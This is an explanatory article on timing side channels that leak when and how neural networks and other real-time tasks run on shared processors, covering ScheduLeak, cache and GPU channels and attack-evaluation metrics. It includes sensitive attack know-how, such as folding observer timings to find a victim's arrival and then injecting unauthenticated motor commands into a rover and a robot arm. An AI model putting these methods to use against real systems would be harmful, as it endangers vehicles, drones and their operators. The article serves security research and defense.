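# Timing side channels that reveal neural-network inference on shared hardware

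## How sharing a processor lets one program time another

A side channel leaks information about a computation through a by-product, such as its duration or power consumption, rather than through its output. In a timing side channel, the attacker measures how long something takes, very often a piece of the attacker's own code, and infers what another program on the same machine was doing. *Side-Channel Attack*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists timing alongside power consumption and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. That entry concerns cryptographic hardware, where the secret is usually a short key. A neural network has larger and more varied secrets, but it leaks them in the same way. It occupies hardware that other programs also use, which makes those programs run faster or slower.

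A covert channel depends on the same physical effects but has a cooperating sender. *Time Protection* (2018), a paper on operating-system design, follows Lampson (1973) in defining the term broadly as a flow of information through a mechanism not intended to carry it. In the narrow sense, one program deliberately sends information to another across a boundary that should separate them. NIST's *covert timing channel* entry describes the timing version, in which one program varies its own use of a resource so that a second program sees its response times change. In a side channel, the sender is an unwitting victim that leaks information through its normal operation.

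Colluding programs can exploit shared hardware more fully than a program spying on a victim can, so covert channels tend to carry much more data per second than side channels. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) therefore treats the capacity of a covert channel as an upper bound on that of the side channel that uses the same mechanism. Closing the covert channel also closes the side channel. A fast covert channel is evidence that a side channel could exist, but poor evidence of how much an unwitting victim would leak.

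### What the attacker wants to know

An attacker who times a neural network may want to learn when it runs, which network it is, or what input it received. All three kinds of attack usually target inference, the running of a trained network on an input. Some instead target training, the much longer process that sets the network's numerical weights.

Knowing when a program runs matters most on machines that act in the physical world. Chen, Mohan and colleagues (2018), in *A Novel Side-Channel in Real-Time Schedulers*, give the example of an adversary who wants to know when and where a vehicle uses its on-board camera for reconnaissance. They also point out that an attack on a control system often works only if it happens at the right moment, and that an attacker who has to guess that moment risks resetting the whole system before achieving anything.

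Otterness (2022), in *Developing Real-Time GPU-Sharing Platforms for Artificial-Intelligence Applications*, describes a neural network as a sequence of functions that turns data such as an image into an output such as the label "pedestrian". Many small units called neurons do the arithmetic, and designers arrange them in layers that run one after another. A convolution layer applies the same operation to many small patches of neighbouring pixels, which makes it good at finding edges and corners wherever they occur. A pooling layer shrinks the result. In a fully connected layer, every neuron uses every output of the previous layer. Layers of different kinds and sizes need different amounts of arithmetic and memory, so they take different amounts of time and access different stretches of data. The order and dimensions of the layers, which make up the network's architecture, therefore produce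 a timing pattern that can identify the network.

The side-channel survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they target the architecture, the parameters (weights) or the inputs. A competitor who steals an architecture can imitate the design without paying for the experiments that led to it, and an attacker can use it to prepare inputs that fool the model. Weights are harder to steal. BarraCUDA, one attack in the survey, recovered them from a small NVIDIA board, but it used an electromagnetic probe close to the chip and about 15 million recordings taken over ten days. Timing attacks by software on the same machine need no probe or physical access, but they mostly reveal coarser information.

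Running time can reveal information about an input only if it depends on that input. Many networks do the same arithmetic for every image, but a multi-exit network can return a prediction from an early layer when its confidence is high enough, and some implementations save time by skipping multiplications by zero.

### Why a vehicle runs so much on one chip

This kind of timing matters only when programs share a computer. Otterness writes that builders of autonomous vehicles want fewer and less powerful computers, with several applications sharing each one, to reduce size, weight and power use. In a car or drone, the perception network that finds pedestrians, the planner that chooses a path and the software that drives the motors may then run on a single chip, alongside code from outside suppliers for logging, radio links or a camera gimbal.

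NVIDIA's Jetson TX2, one of the boards Otterness used, has six processor cores, in a group of four and a group of two. The cores in each group share a 2 MB second-level cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. A graphics processor (GPU) on the same chip shares 8 GB of main memory with all six cores. Two programs on such a board can therefore share several parts of the hardware even when neither can read the other's data.

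These machines also have to meet deadlines, which helps the attacker. Davis's slides, *Uniprocessor Real-Time Scheduling*, define a real-time system as one that must respond to outside events within a specified time. In a "hard" real-time system, such as flight control, a missed deadline counts as a failure of the application. Otterness gives the example of a network that looks for road works, whose correct answer is worthless if it arrives after the car has reached the barrier. Engineers therefore make the timing of every program as regular and predictable as they can, and regular behaviour is easier to infer from outside.

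### Fixed priorities and the response-time equation

A single core can run only one program at a time, and the operating system's scheduler decides which. Real-time engineers describe the software as a set of tasks, each of which releases an endless series of jobs. A periodic task $i$ releases one job every $T_i$ milliseconds, its period. Each job needs at most $C_i$ milliseconds of processor time, its worst-case execution time, and must finish by a deadline, which in the simplest case is the task's next release. The response time $R_i$ is the time from a job's release to its completion, including any waiting.

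Under fixed-priority scheduling, the designer gives each task a rank, and the scheduler always runs the highest-ranked task that has work to do. A preemptive scheduler suspends a running job when a job from a higher-ranked task arrives, and resumes it afterwards. Chen and colleagues describe single-core systems with a preemptive, fixed-priority scheduler as the most common class of real-time system in practice.

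Before such a system goes into service, the designer must check that even the least important task will meet its deadline. The usual tool is this equation, where the sum runs over all tasks *j* with a higher priority than task *i*:

$$R_i = C_i + \sum_{j} C_j \,\lceil R_i / T_j \rceil$$

The half-brackets mean "round up". Within a span of length $R_i$, a higher-priority task with period $T_j$ can release at most $\lceil R_i/T_j \rceil$ jobs, each of which delays task *i* by up to $C_j$. $R_i$ appears on both sides of the equation because a longer wait allows more interruptions, which lengthen the wait further. To solve the equation, the designer starts with $C_i$ as the value of $R_i$ on the right, computes a new value, and substitutes it back in until the result stops changing or passes the deadline.

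Davis, who credits the method to Audsley and colleagues (1993), works through a task that needs 5 units of time and has a deadline of 20. Two tasks have higher priority, one needing 3 units every 7 and the other 2 units every 12. The equation's successive estimates of the response time are 5, 10, 13, 15, 18 and 18 again, so the job finishes within 18 units and the system meets its deadlines. This worst case occurs when all the tasks release a job at the same moment. Fuller versions of the equation add one term for the time a lower-priority task holding a shared resource may block the job, and another for small irregularities in release times.

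The equation that designers use as a safety check also describes a timing leak. The sum is the time task *i* loses to other tasks, and task *i* can measure the total with a clock. The formula doesn't depend on what the other tasks compute, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a motor controller.

### A worked example with two tasks

In this example, one core runs two tasks. A perception network has high priority, a period of 50 ms and an execution time of 15 ms. A small program called the observer has low priority, a period of 20 ms and an execution time of 2 ms. Both release their first job at time 0. For the observer, the equation gives 2 ms, then 2 + 15 = 17 ms, then 17 ms again. This response time is within the observer's 20 ms deadline, so a designer would approve the arrangement.

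The network runs from 0 to 15 ms, from 50 to 65 ms, and so on. The observer's first job arrives at 0, waits 15 ms, runs for 2 and finishes after 17. Its jobs at 20 and 40 ms find the core free and take 2 ms each. The job at 60 ms arrives while the network is still busy, starts at 65 and finishes at 67, a response time of 7 ms. The job at 80 ms takes 2 ms, and at 100 ms the pattern begins again. If the network finishes in 8 ms, the numbers change:

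| Release of the observer's job | Response time, network takes 15 ms | Response time, network takes 8 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 17 ms | 10 ms |
| 20 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| 40 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| 60 ms | 7 ms | 2 ms |
| 80 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms |

The attacker subtracts the observer's own 2 ms to get the delays. In the 15 ms case, the first delay covers the network's whole run, and the 5 ms delay at 60 ms means the next run ended at 65 ms. The attacker has learned when the network ran and for how long, without reading its memory or seeing its output. The drop from 17 to 10 ms also reveals that the network finished early, perhaps because of an easier input or a switch to a smaller model.

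The example is easier for the attacker than most real systems because it assumes the attacker knows the two tasks started together. Without that knowledge, the attacker could still tell when each run ended, but not when it started. The observer finished undisturbed at 42 ms and found the core busy at 60 ms, so the run then in progress could have begun at any time between. The 8 ms network's run from 50 to 58 ms leaves no trace because it falls entirely between two observer jobs.

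The same two tasks would also make a covert channel if the network's supplier had planted code that ran for 15 ms to send a "one" and 8 ms to send a "zero". The observer could tell them apart on every run, because it would measure either 17 ms for a one and 10 ms for a zero, or 7 ms and 2 ms. The channel would carry one bit every 50 ms, or 20 bits a second. A network without such code leaks far less if its running time seldom changes.

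Other tasks can make it harder to infer the victim's running time from the observer's delays. *Investigating Timing-Based Information Leakage in Data Flow-Driven Real-Time Systems* (Babar, Hammadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tasks. The victim has a period of 10 units and normally needs 1 unit of time, but needs 3 when something unusual happens. A middle-priority task with a period of 15 needs 2 or 3 units. The observer has a period of 30 and always needs 2. The paper's first estimate counts every higher-priority job that could fall within the observer's period, and puts the observer's response time at 9 to 11 units when the victim's jobs are short and 15 to 17 when they are long. The full equation gives smaller figures, 5 or 6 units for short jobs and 7 or 8 for long ones, and the two ranges still do not overlap. But if the middle task sometimes needed 4 units, a response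 time of 7 could mean either a long victim job or a long middle one, and a single measurement could not distinguish them. Attacks on real schedules therefore rely on statistics over many jobs.

The attack also requires the observer to always yield to the victim, which not every rule for ranking tasks ensures. The rate-monotonic rule gives higher priority to tasks with shorter periods, so it would rank the 20 ms observer above the 50 ms network, and an attacker would need a task with a period longer than 50 ms. Under another common rule, earliest deadline first, the ranking can change from job to job. *On Scheduler Side-Channels in Dynamic-Priority Real-Time Systems* (2020) identifies this as the main obstacle to carrying the attack over, because no task always outranks another, and proposes different algorithms for such systems. In the two-task example, each observer job is due 20 ms after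 its release, always before the network's current job, so the observer would run first every time and record 2, 2, 2, 2, 2.

### Caches, GPUs and on-core accelerators

The scheduler leaks timing information only between tasks that take turns on the same core. On a chip with six cores, the observing program may well run on a different core from the neural network, and then it needs another side channel.

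The processor's caches are the most familiar source of these timing leaks. A core can fetch data from a cache much faster than from main memory, but the cache is small, so new data pushes old data out. Several cores often share the last and largest level of cache. When a network on one core reads its weights through that level, it pushes out some of the data used by a program on another core, and that program then waits longer to read it. By timing reads, an attacker can learn which parts of the cache the victim has used, which is much more detailed than knowing when the victim ran. A network reuses the same library routines and blocks of numbers for each layer, which is why Mohammadi and colleagues find caches among the main routes by which attackers recover an architecture from a CPU.

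GPUs do much of the heavy arithmetic for neural networks, and programs share them differently from CPUs. A program on the CPU copies data into GPU memory, has the GPU run code on it and copies the results back. According to Otterness, a program running a small network may repeat this several hundred times to analyse one image. When several applications want the GPU, it may give each one a time slice, a short interval of exclusive use, before switching to the next, so an application's progress depends on what the others have requested. On chips like the TX2, the GPU also competes with the CPU cores for main memory. NVIDIA does not publish the order in which its GPUs take up waiting work, so Otterness had to work it out by experiment. This lack of documentation is a serious problem for an engineer who must guarantee a deadline, but less so for an attacker, who can measure the delays without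 knowing the rules that cause them.

Some recent processors also contain circuits inside the core for multiplying matrices, the main operation in a neural network. These on-core accelerators avoid sending work to a separate chip, and successive programs on the core share them too. If such a circuit powers down when idle and takes time to power up, the speed of one program's first multiplication depends on whether another program has recently done one. Mohammadi and colleagues warn more generally that new kinds of AI hardware reach the market before anyone fully understands their side channels.

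### Where the attacker starts

The attacks in this field share most of a threat model, the list of what the attacker can do at the outset. The attacker runs an unprivileged program on the same machine as the victim, called a co-resident program. This program can read a clock, but it cannot read the victim's memory or alter the operating system, and the attacker cannot attach instruments to the machine.

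In Chen and colleagues' scheduler attack, the attacker controls one user-level task with a lower priority than the victim, can read a system timer, and knows the victim's period. Reading the time needs no special rights on most operating systems. They argue that the period often follows from the physics of the machine being controlled, so an attacker can work it out in advance. The attacker does not need to know about all the other tasks or when the victim first started. Babar and colleagues assume more, treating the scheduling algorithm, the task parameters and the resulting schedule as public. This is a cautious assumption for a defender, but an attack that succeeds under it might fail if the attacker knew less.

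The observer must also stay within a fixed budget of processor time. If it overruns, other tasks may miss their deadlines, or a watchdog timer may reset the system and remove the attacker. The spying therefore has to fit into the time left over from the task's legitimate work. For this reason, Babar and colleagues avoid using neural networks for the analysis, since heavy computation inside the observer could make it late and reveal its presence.

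An attacker who wants to identify a network, and not just time it, usually also needs reference traces from known networks. The common way to get them is to run those networks on a device of the same type as the victim's and record the traces. The attacker then compares the victim's trace with this collection. Development boards and many consumer drones are sold openly, so the attacker can often buy the device. The method works less well if the victim's network is unlike any in the collection, or if the victim's device runs a different mix of other programs.

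In a public cloud, an attacker may only need to rent a share of the machine, and *Time Protection* gives a malicious virtual machine next to the victim's as a typical case. A vehicle's computer is harder to get into. Chen and colleagues list compromised insiders, flaws in software or networks, and the supply chain, because many vendors contribute code to an aircraft or a car and the company that assembles it may not have inspected all of that code. They add that researchers have found commercial drones with design flaws that leave them open to compromise. Babar and colleagues mention unknown software bugs and social engineering, the tricking of people into granting access. Both groups assume that the intruder already has access, so their results measure what an intruder could gain with a minor, unprivileged task. Their experiments do not address how likely someone is to get that far.

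### How researchers score an attack

An attack of this kind produces guesses, and a single percentage can make it look more effective than it is. Suppose a network runs 100 times, and 10 of those runs are long, which signals something important. An observer flags 12 runs as long, and 8 of those are in fact long.

Precision is the share of flagged runs that were long, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of long runs that the observer flagged, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), here about 73%. It is low if either of the two is low, so an attacker cannot raise it much by flagging every run or only the one run that is certain. Accuracy, the share of all 100 runs classified correctly, is 94%, but this figure is misleadingly high because a program that called every run short without measuring anything would score 90%.

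That last figure is a baseline, the score available without any leak. The fair baseline depends on the task. Blind guessing picks the right network out of twenty equally likely candidates 5% of the time, so an attack that is right 60% of the time reveals a great deal. In the long-run example above, only a tenth of all runs are long, so flagging runs at random gives a precision of about 10% however many are flagged.

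Babar and colleagues report higher precision than random selection and false-positive rates below 25%. The false-positive rate is normally the share of ordinary runs that the attacker wrongly flags, so when important runs are rare, even a modest rate can make most alarms false. With 90 short runs and 10 long ones, a rate of 25% means about 22 false alarms. Even if the attacker also caught every long run, fewer than a third of the alarms would be correct. That may be enough to estimate roughly how often a drone's camera network is under heavy load, but an attacker who gets one chance to act at the right millisecond would need higher precision.

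## Predicting when a periodic task will run: ScheduLeak

An attacker who must act at the right millisecond can time the attack more easily when the victim runs at fixed intervals, because one known start time gives all the later ones. If the first job of a 50 ms task arrives 12 ms after the machine starts, the next ones arrive at 62 ms, 112 ms and so on. Those first 12 ms are called the task's initial offset. The offset depends on the machine's state at start-up, so even someone with the complete design documents may not know it. ScheduLeak, an attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2018 and revised in 2019, recovers the offset from the times at which the attacker's own task ran.

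Before ScheduLeak, researchers knew that two colluding programs could use a scheduler as a covert channel, and some had studied side channels between users of a shared network queue. Chen (2020), in *Scheduler Side-Channels in Preemptive Real-Time Systems*, presents ScheduLeak as the work that introduced the scheduler side channel in fixed-priority real-time systems. The attacker has to know the victim's period and that the system uses preemptive fixed-priority scheduling. An attacker who cannot infer the period from the physics of the machine may be able to recover it from a recorded schedule. Chen cites work by Liu and colleagues, who did this for critical tasks by analysing the frequencies in the schedule.

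### An earlier attack that rebuilt the whole schedule

The first version of ScheduLeak needed much more information. In *A Reconnaissance Attack Mechanism for Fixed-Priority Real-Time Systems*, Chen, Ghassami and colleagues (2017) assumed that the attacker knew every task's period and execution time, perhaps from breaking into a supplier. The observer had the lowest priority, so it ran only when the core was otherwise free, and it read a clock in a loop. A jump between two readings meant that other tasks had run in between.

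Each of these busy intervals may contain jobs from several tasks, and the algorithm uses the interval's length to work out which tasks ran. In the paper's example, three tasks need 1, 2 and 2 units of time and have periods of 5, 6 and 10. A busy interval of 3 units must contain one job of the 1-unit task and one job of either 2-unit task. The algorithm then uses the other busy intervals to narrow down when each task can arrive, and finds that the task with a period of 6 was due in this interval, which leaves no time for the task with a period of 10.

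The researchers simulated 6,000 random sets of 10 to 15 tasks. They scored each attempt by how far the inferred start times were from the true ones, relative to each task's period, with 1 being perfect. The average was 0.979 when execution times never varied. It fell to 0.95 when tasks typically used 80% of their worst-case time, with some variation, and to 0.929 when they typically used 60% and varied more widely. Random guesses scored between 0.04 and 0.45. On a small development board, the whole analysis of a ten-task system took 828 ms and scored 0.9977. But the number of job combinations to check can double with each additional task, and few attackers will have the full task list. The later version of ScheduLeak avoids both problems by looking for only one victim task.

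### Folding the timeline

The victim has higher priority than the observer, so the observer cannot run when the victim arrives or while the victim is running. The attacker can therefore rule out any time the observer ran as an arrival time for the victim. One observation gives the attacker little information, but the attacker can combine many because the victim's period is fixed.

The observer records when each stretch of its own execution began and ended. The attacker divides these times by the victim's period and keeps the remainders, so with a 50 ms period, a run from 65 to 67 ms becomes 15 to 17 ms. This folds the recording onto a single period, in which the victim always arrives at the same position. The attacker then discards every position where the observer ran at least once. This never removes the victim's arrival or the positions after it, for at least the length of the victim's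 shortest run. Other high-priority tasks leave gaps too, but they have different periods or irregular arrivals, so their gaps tend to fill in as the recording gets longer. The attacker picks the widest remaining gap and takes its start as the victim's arrival.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a victim that needs 2 units of time every 8 and first arrives at time 1. The observer has a period of 10, and another task with a period of 6 has higher priority than both. The observer records one unit of running time starting at each of 0, 12, 20, 30 and 43. Modulo the victim's period of 8, these times are 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. That leaves a gap from 1 to 3 and one-unit gaps starting at 5 and 7. The widest gap starts at 1, which matches the victim's first arrival.

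In the example, the perception network runs for 15 ms every 50 ms, the observer has a period of 20 ms, and both start at time 0. The table shows when the observer runs if its jobs take 2 ms and if they take 5 ms. The pattern repeats every 100 ms.

| Release of the observer's job | 2 ms job runs | Folded to 50 ms | 5 ms job runs | Folded to 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 15–17 | 15–17 | 15–20 | 15–20 |
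| 20 ms | 20–22 | 20–22 | 20–25 | 20–25 |
| 40 ms | 40–42 | 40–42 | 40–45 | 40–45 |
| 60 ms | 65–67 | 15–17 | 65–70 | 15–20 |
| 80 ms | 80–82 | 30–32 | 80–85 | 30–35 |

With 2 ms jobs, the widest gap starts at 42 ms and ends 15 ms into the next period, a width of 23 ms. The attacker's estimate is the start of the gap, 42 ms, which is 8 ms before the network's true arrival at 50 ms. With 5 ms jobs, the gap starts at 45 ms and the error shrinks to 5 ms. If the attacker has picked the right gap, any error makes the estimate early, because the true arrival lies inside the gap. An early estimate is often more useful than a late one. Chen and colleagues (2017) also chose the earliest possible arrival when several remained, so that an attack timed by it would not miss the job.

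### How much the observer must run

Only observer jobs that run shortly before the network arrives can correct this error. In the example, the observer's releases always fold to 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 ms. The last job before the network arrives starts at 40 ms, and the longer it runs, the closer the start of the gap moves to 50 ms. A job would have to last 10 ms to reach the next release position.

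That spacing is the greatest common divisor (GCD) of the two periods, and it gives the paper's coverage condition. If the observer has period $p_o$ and execution time $e_o$, and the victim has period $p_v$, the observer's scheduled execution reaches every position in the victim's period when

$$e_o \ge \mathrm{GCD}(p_o, p_v)$$

The pattern of releases repeats after the least common multiple (LCM) of the periods, during which the observer gets LCM/$p_o$ jobs. Their combined length must be at least $p_v$, and since the LCM equals $p_o p_v$/GCD, this simplifies to the condition above. Chen and colleagues call $e_o$/GCD the coverage ratio, which is 0.2 for the 2 ms observer and 0.5 for the 5 ms one. A ratio of 1 or more does not guarantee success, because other high-priority tasks can keep the observer from running at its scheduled times.

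In this example the observer cannot run for longer, because a 10 ms job that waited 15 ms for the network would finish after 25 ms and miss its 20 ms deadline. Changing the observer's period would work better. With a period of 21 ms the GCD drops to 1 ms, so 2 ms jobs are more than enough, and after 1,050 ms the gap would start where the network arrives. An attacker who has taken over an existing periodic task may be unable to change its period. A sporadic task, which has a minimum interval between jobs but no fixed period, gives the attacker more freedom.

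If the coverage ratio is above 1, the observer needs to record only one GCD's worth of running time in each job and can spend the rest on its legitimate work. Chen and colleagues suggest that designers choose task parameters to keep coverage low, but acknowledge that this may be impossible in systems already in service. With periods of 25 and 50 ms, for example, the observer would need 25 ms of processor time in every 25 ms, which would leave no time for the network to run. In *Indistinguishability Prevents Scheduler Side Channels in Real-Time Systems*, Chen, Sanyal and Mohan instead propose a scheduler that makes critical tasks' timing harder to recognise.

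### How well it works in simulation

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on 12,000 randomly generated sets of 5 to 15 tasks. Half the tasks in each set were periodic and half sporadic, with periods between 100 and 1,000 clock ticks and execution times that varied from job to job. In the main tests, the observer always met the coverage condition.

The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if it found the victim's offset to the exact tick. For near misses, they used a precision ratio, equal to 1 minus the ratio of the error to half the victim's period. The two estimates in the 50 ms example, wrong by 8 and 5 ms, would score 0.68 and 0.80. A random guess would score 0.5 on average, so these scores are less impressive than they look. Exact success is a much harder test, which a random guess would pass less than 1% of the time in most of these task sets.

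After recording for five LCMs, the attack found the exact offset in more than 97% of cases, with an average precision ratio above 0.99. Longer recordings added very little. Results were much worse when the observer could not reach every position. With a coverage ratio of 0.4 to 0.5, the success rate was 59.9% and the precision ratio was 0.819.

The attack also did worse with many tasks, on a lightly loaded processor, and especially against the highest-priority victim. The simulations ranked tasks by the rate-monotonic rule, so the highest-priority task had the shortest period and tended to have short runs. Short runs leave a narrow gap, which the algorithm can confuse with a leftover gap from another task. The mix of periodic and sporadic tasks changed performance by less than 1%.

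### A rover and a simulated drone

Chen and colleagues also tested the attack on a small rover they built around a Raspberry Pi 3, which ran a real-time version of Linux and the open-source autopilot ArduPilot. The victim was a control task that updated the steering and throttle signals every 20 ms, and the observer ran every 50 ms. After one second of recording, the attack reached a precision ratio of 0.9985, which corresponds to an error of about 15 microseconds.

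A separate attacker process then sent its own steering and throttle values just after each of the victim's updates. The motor board accepted them because it did not authenticate commands. The attacker's values were in effect 85% of the time, and the rover stopped responding to its operator. The process used only 2.6% of the processor.

An attack was effective if it came in the first 8.3 ms after the victim's arrival, so an attacker who picked a random offset would have had a 41.5% chance of success. Knowing the schedule therefore made the takeover far more reliable, though it was possible only because authentication was missing.

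The victim in the other demonstration was more like a perception network. It was an image-processing task with a period of 33 ms on a simulated surveillance drone, whose control software ran on a real development board. Four other tasks, unknown to the attacker, shared the processor. The attacker's observer task had the lowest priority and a period of 40 ms. It reached a precision ratio of 0.99 in about four seconds, which corresponds to an error of roughly 0.2 ms.

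To find out where the drone was taking high-resolution pictures, the attacker had the observer fill the processor's cache with its own data before the victim ran and check afterwards how much the victim had pushed out. When the observer did this in every period without knowing the schedule, the other tasks' cache use hid the signal. Once it knew the victim's arrival times, it could skip 96.9% of the measurements and measure only right around the victim's runs. Four spikes then stood out, one for each time the camera had switched to high resolution. The attacker could locate the places of interest by matching the spikes to the drone's route, which it had to obtain by other means. The paper reports only one simulated flight, which shows that the attack is feasible but gives no error rate.

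### When priorities change from job to job

ScheduLeak requires the victim to always have higher priority than the observer. Under earliest-deadline-first scheduling, the observer may keep running when the victim arrives, and the fold would then discard the position the attacker is looking for.

Some observations are still usable. Suppose the observer has a period of 80 ms and the network still has one of 50 ms. An observer job released at time 0 is due at 80 ms. A network job arriving at 20 ms would be due at 70 ms and would take the core immediately, so if the observer is running at 20 ms, no network job has arrived then. A network job arriving at 40 ms would be due at 90 ms and would have to wait, so the observer could be running at 40 ms whether or not a network job had arrived. In general, the observer can rule out an arrival only when it is running within $p_o - p_v$ of its release,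 here 30 ms. An observer with a shorter period than the victim's cannot rule out any arrivals this way.

Chen and his co-authors developed a set of algorithms called DyPS for this kind of scheduler. On synthetic task sets, DyPS inferred the victim's timing with high precision and did better than ScheduLeak under earliest deadline first. Switching to that policy therefore makes the attack harder but does not close the side channel.

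### Would it work on a neural network?

The rover's victim was a motor-control task, and the drone's was an image-processing task that the paper does not describe as a neural network. However, the fold does not depend on what the victim computes, so a perception network would leave the same kind of gap if it ran on one CPU core at a fixed rate, with a higher priority than the observer. A long-running network should be an easier target than a motor controller because it leaves a wider gap.

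Variable execution time does little to hide a network's arrival. If the 15 ms network sometimes finishes in 8 ms, the observer will sometimes run sooner after it, and the gap will shrink from 23 to 16 ms. Only the end of the gap moves. The gap still starts at 42 ms, so the attacker's estimate of the arrival time doesn't change. However, the attacker can't tell from the fold which runs were short, and has to go back to the individual response times to find out.

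Irregular arrivals are a more serious obstacle. Chen and colleagues assume that the victim's releases have negligible jitter, but a network may wait for camera frames that do not arrive at perfectly even intervals. If the true period were 50.05 ms and the attacker folded at 50 ms, the arrival would drift by 1 ms every second. A dropped frame could be worse. If the network skipped one run, the observer might run when the network should have started, and the algorithm would permanently discard the correct position. An attacker could instead count how often the observer ran at each position and look for the lowest counts, but Chen and colleagues did not test that algorithm.

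Many networks also run mostly on a GPU. If the network's program on the CPU waits by repeatedly checking whether the GPU has finished, it keeps the core busy and the gap remains. If it sleeps instead, the observer can run while the GPU works, and the fold reflects only the time the network spends on the CPU. If that is 3 ms at the start of each run, the 2 ms observer would find a gap of 11 ms instead of 23 ms, while the meaningless gaps elsewhere in the period are up to 8 ms wide. The attacker would still choose correctly in this two-task example, but could easily pick the wrong gap with more tasks on the core. This is consistent with the simulations, in which short victims were the hardest to find.

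On a chip with several cores, the observer may run on a different core from the network, or the operating system may move either program between cores. The observer can then run at the same time as the network, so the observer running no longer shows that the network is not. Programs on different cores can still affect each other's timing. *Demo* (Li, Sudvarg and colleagues, 2024) starts from earlier findings that an unprivileged task can disturb critical tasks by competing for hardware the cores share. But this competition only slows a program down, and the fold can use only complete stops.

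## Inferring what a drone or vehicle is doing from changes of mode

An observer that records the length of each delay can learn from slowdowns as well as complete stops. The length depends on how much work the other programs had, which on a vehicle or drone often depends on outside events. A camera may record in more detail when someone approaches, and localisation software may calculate more when a car turns. Chen and colleagues used ScheduLeak to predict when a periodic task would next run. Two later attacks use the observer's own timing to infer what the machine is doing.

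### Long and short jobs from the same task

Babar and colleagues study tasks whose jobs come in two lengths. Most jobs, which the paper calls typical, are short, but a few, called critical, are long because something unusual has happened. One example is a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a position or speed from noisy sensors. The filter always projects its last estimate forward, but when a new sensor reading arrives, it must also combine the reading with that estimate, which takes longer. An attacker who can pick out the long jobs learns when the system is handling new data or responding to an event.

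The attacker controls a low-priority observer on the same core and knows every task's period and execution times. A single response time is still hard to interpret because it includes delays from all the higher-priority tasks. If three victim jobs fit between two observer jobs, and each can be typical or critical, there are 2³ = 8 possible sequences, and the other tasks multiply that number. Babar and colleagues first predict the observer's next response time, then decide which kind of victim job would explain it.

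For the prediction they use a probabilistic suffix tree, which stores short sequences of past response times and counts what came after each one. If $N(S)$ is the number of times the sequence $S$ occurred, and $N(Sa)$ the number of times the value $a$ followed it, the estimated probability that $a$ comes next is

$$P(a \mid S) = \frac{N(Sa)}{N(S)}$$

The observer finds the longest stored sequence that matches its latest measurements and predicts the value that most often followed it. In the paper's example, three response times A, B and C form the pattern ABACABBCA, repeated to give 1,200 values. The pair AB is followed by A 134 times and by B 133 times, so it is not enough to predict the next value. Including the value before the pair is enough, because A always follows AAB and B always follows CAB.

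The second step uses K-means clustering to divide the response times into two groups, with the values in each as close as possible to their group's average. The boundary between the groups becomes a cut-off. In another of the paper's examples, the observer measures response times of 43, 45, 47, 49 and 51 units, and the cut-off is 46. If the predicted response time is above 46, the observer concludes that the victim will run a critical job.

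The response-time equation shows how this rule can go wrong. In that example, the victim needs 2 or 6 units of time every 30, and three other tasks also have priority over the observer. If all the tasks release a job together and every job is short, the observer finishes after 40 units. Each long victim job adds 4 units, while long jobs from two of the other tasks add 2 and 3. One long victim job alone gives a response time of 44, which is below the cut-off. Long jobs from both of the other tasks give 45 without a long victim job, so no single cut-off can classify both cases correctly. The observer has a period of 100 units but finishes within 53, so victim jobs that arrive at 60 and 90 do not affect its response time.

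### How often the guesses are right

Babar and colleagues first simulated 100 random task sets at each of several processor loads up to 90%. Each set had 7 to 20 tasks with periods of 100 to 900 ms, and a typical job took 70% as long as a critical one. The attacker trained on 50 repetitions of a 4.5-second schedule, which took less than four minutes, and the observer then guessed from its last 20 response times. More than 70% of the guesses were correct when 10% of the victim's jobs were critical, and more than 55% were correct when 20% or 30% were critical, compared with about half for a coin toss. False positives stayed below 25%, compared with as many as 40% for a coin toss.

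The paper's "inference precision" is the number of correct guesses divided by the number of all jobs, which is accuracy, not precision. A program that labeled every job typical would score 90%, 80% and 70% in the three tests.

That program would never find a critical job, so the most important measure is how many the attack found, which the two published measures do not show. Suppose the victim runs 100 jobs, 10 of them critical, and the observer raises false alarms on 18 of the 90 typical jobs, a rate of 20%. If its accuracy is 75%, it made 25 errors and so missed 7 of the 10 critical jobs, whereas at 80% accuracy it made 20 errors and missed only 2.

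Longer training and a longer history made little difference, and about ten past response times were enough. This may be because Babar and colleagues marked critical jobs at random in their simulation. If they drew each job's mode independently, earlier response times contain no information about whether the next job will be critical, and the suffix tree could learn only the regular part of the schedule. Recognising a critical job from a delay it has just caused is easier than predicting one.

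The paper repeats the test with task parameters from ArduPilot, a real drone autopilot whose software for multi-rotor drones has 18 real-time tasks. Babar and colleagues chose the camera task as the victim and a low-priority task that updates the navigation logic as the observer. Between 50% and 70% of the guesses were correct, with false positives again below 25%. The lower end of that range is no better than a coin toss. The researchers did not fly a drone, so the result does not show how much the camera task's running time varies in flight.

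They also measured how much time and memory the attack takes on a Raspberry Pi 4. The attacker builds the tree and the cut-off in advance, so the observer only has to look up the answer, which takes about 1 MB of memory. The paper mostly gives the lookup time as about 50 milliseconds, but in one place as about 50 microseconds. The difference matters to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because a task with a period of 100 ms would spend half of each period on a 50 ms analysis and could easily miss its deadline.

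Two demonstrations used physical machines. In the first, a Raspberry Pi 4 controlled a small robot arm. A typical job moved the arm and its shovel up and down, and a critical job also turned the base. When the observer predicted a critical job, it sent an arbitrary angle to one of the motors. The motor froze, which broke the sequence of movements. As with the rover that Chen and colleagues took over, the damage depended on a second weakness, which was that an unrelated task could command the motors. The paper gives no accuracy for this demonstration.

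The other machine was a surveillance camera at an entrance, also controlled by a Raspberry Pi 4. It took low-resolution images until its software detected movement, then recorded ten seconds of high-resolution video. The motion-detection task shared the processor with the observer and three artificial tasks. The false-positive figure was 16.45%, but Babar and colleagues do not report how many real movements the observer missed.

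### From one task to the whole system

This attack requires the attacker to know which task to watch and how the designers set up the schedule. Aguida and Hasan (2022), in *Work in Progress*, had already looked at a larger change in a system's behaviour. They inferred when a real-time system switched between its regular and secure modes. The system used TrustZone, a processor feature that separates protected code from ordinary programs.

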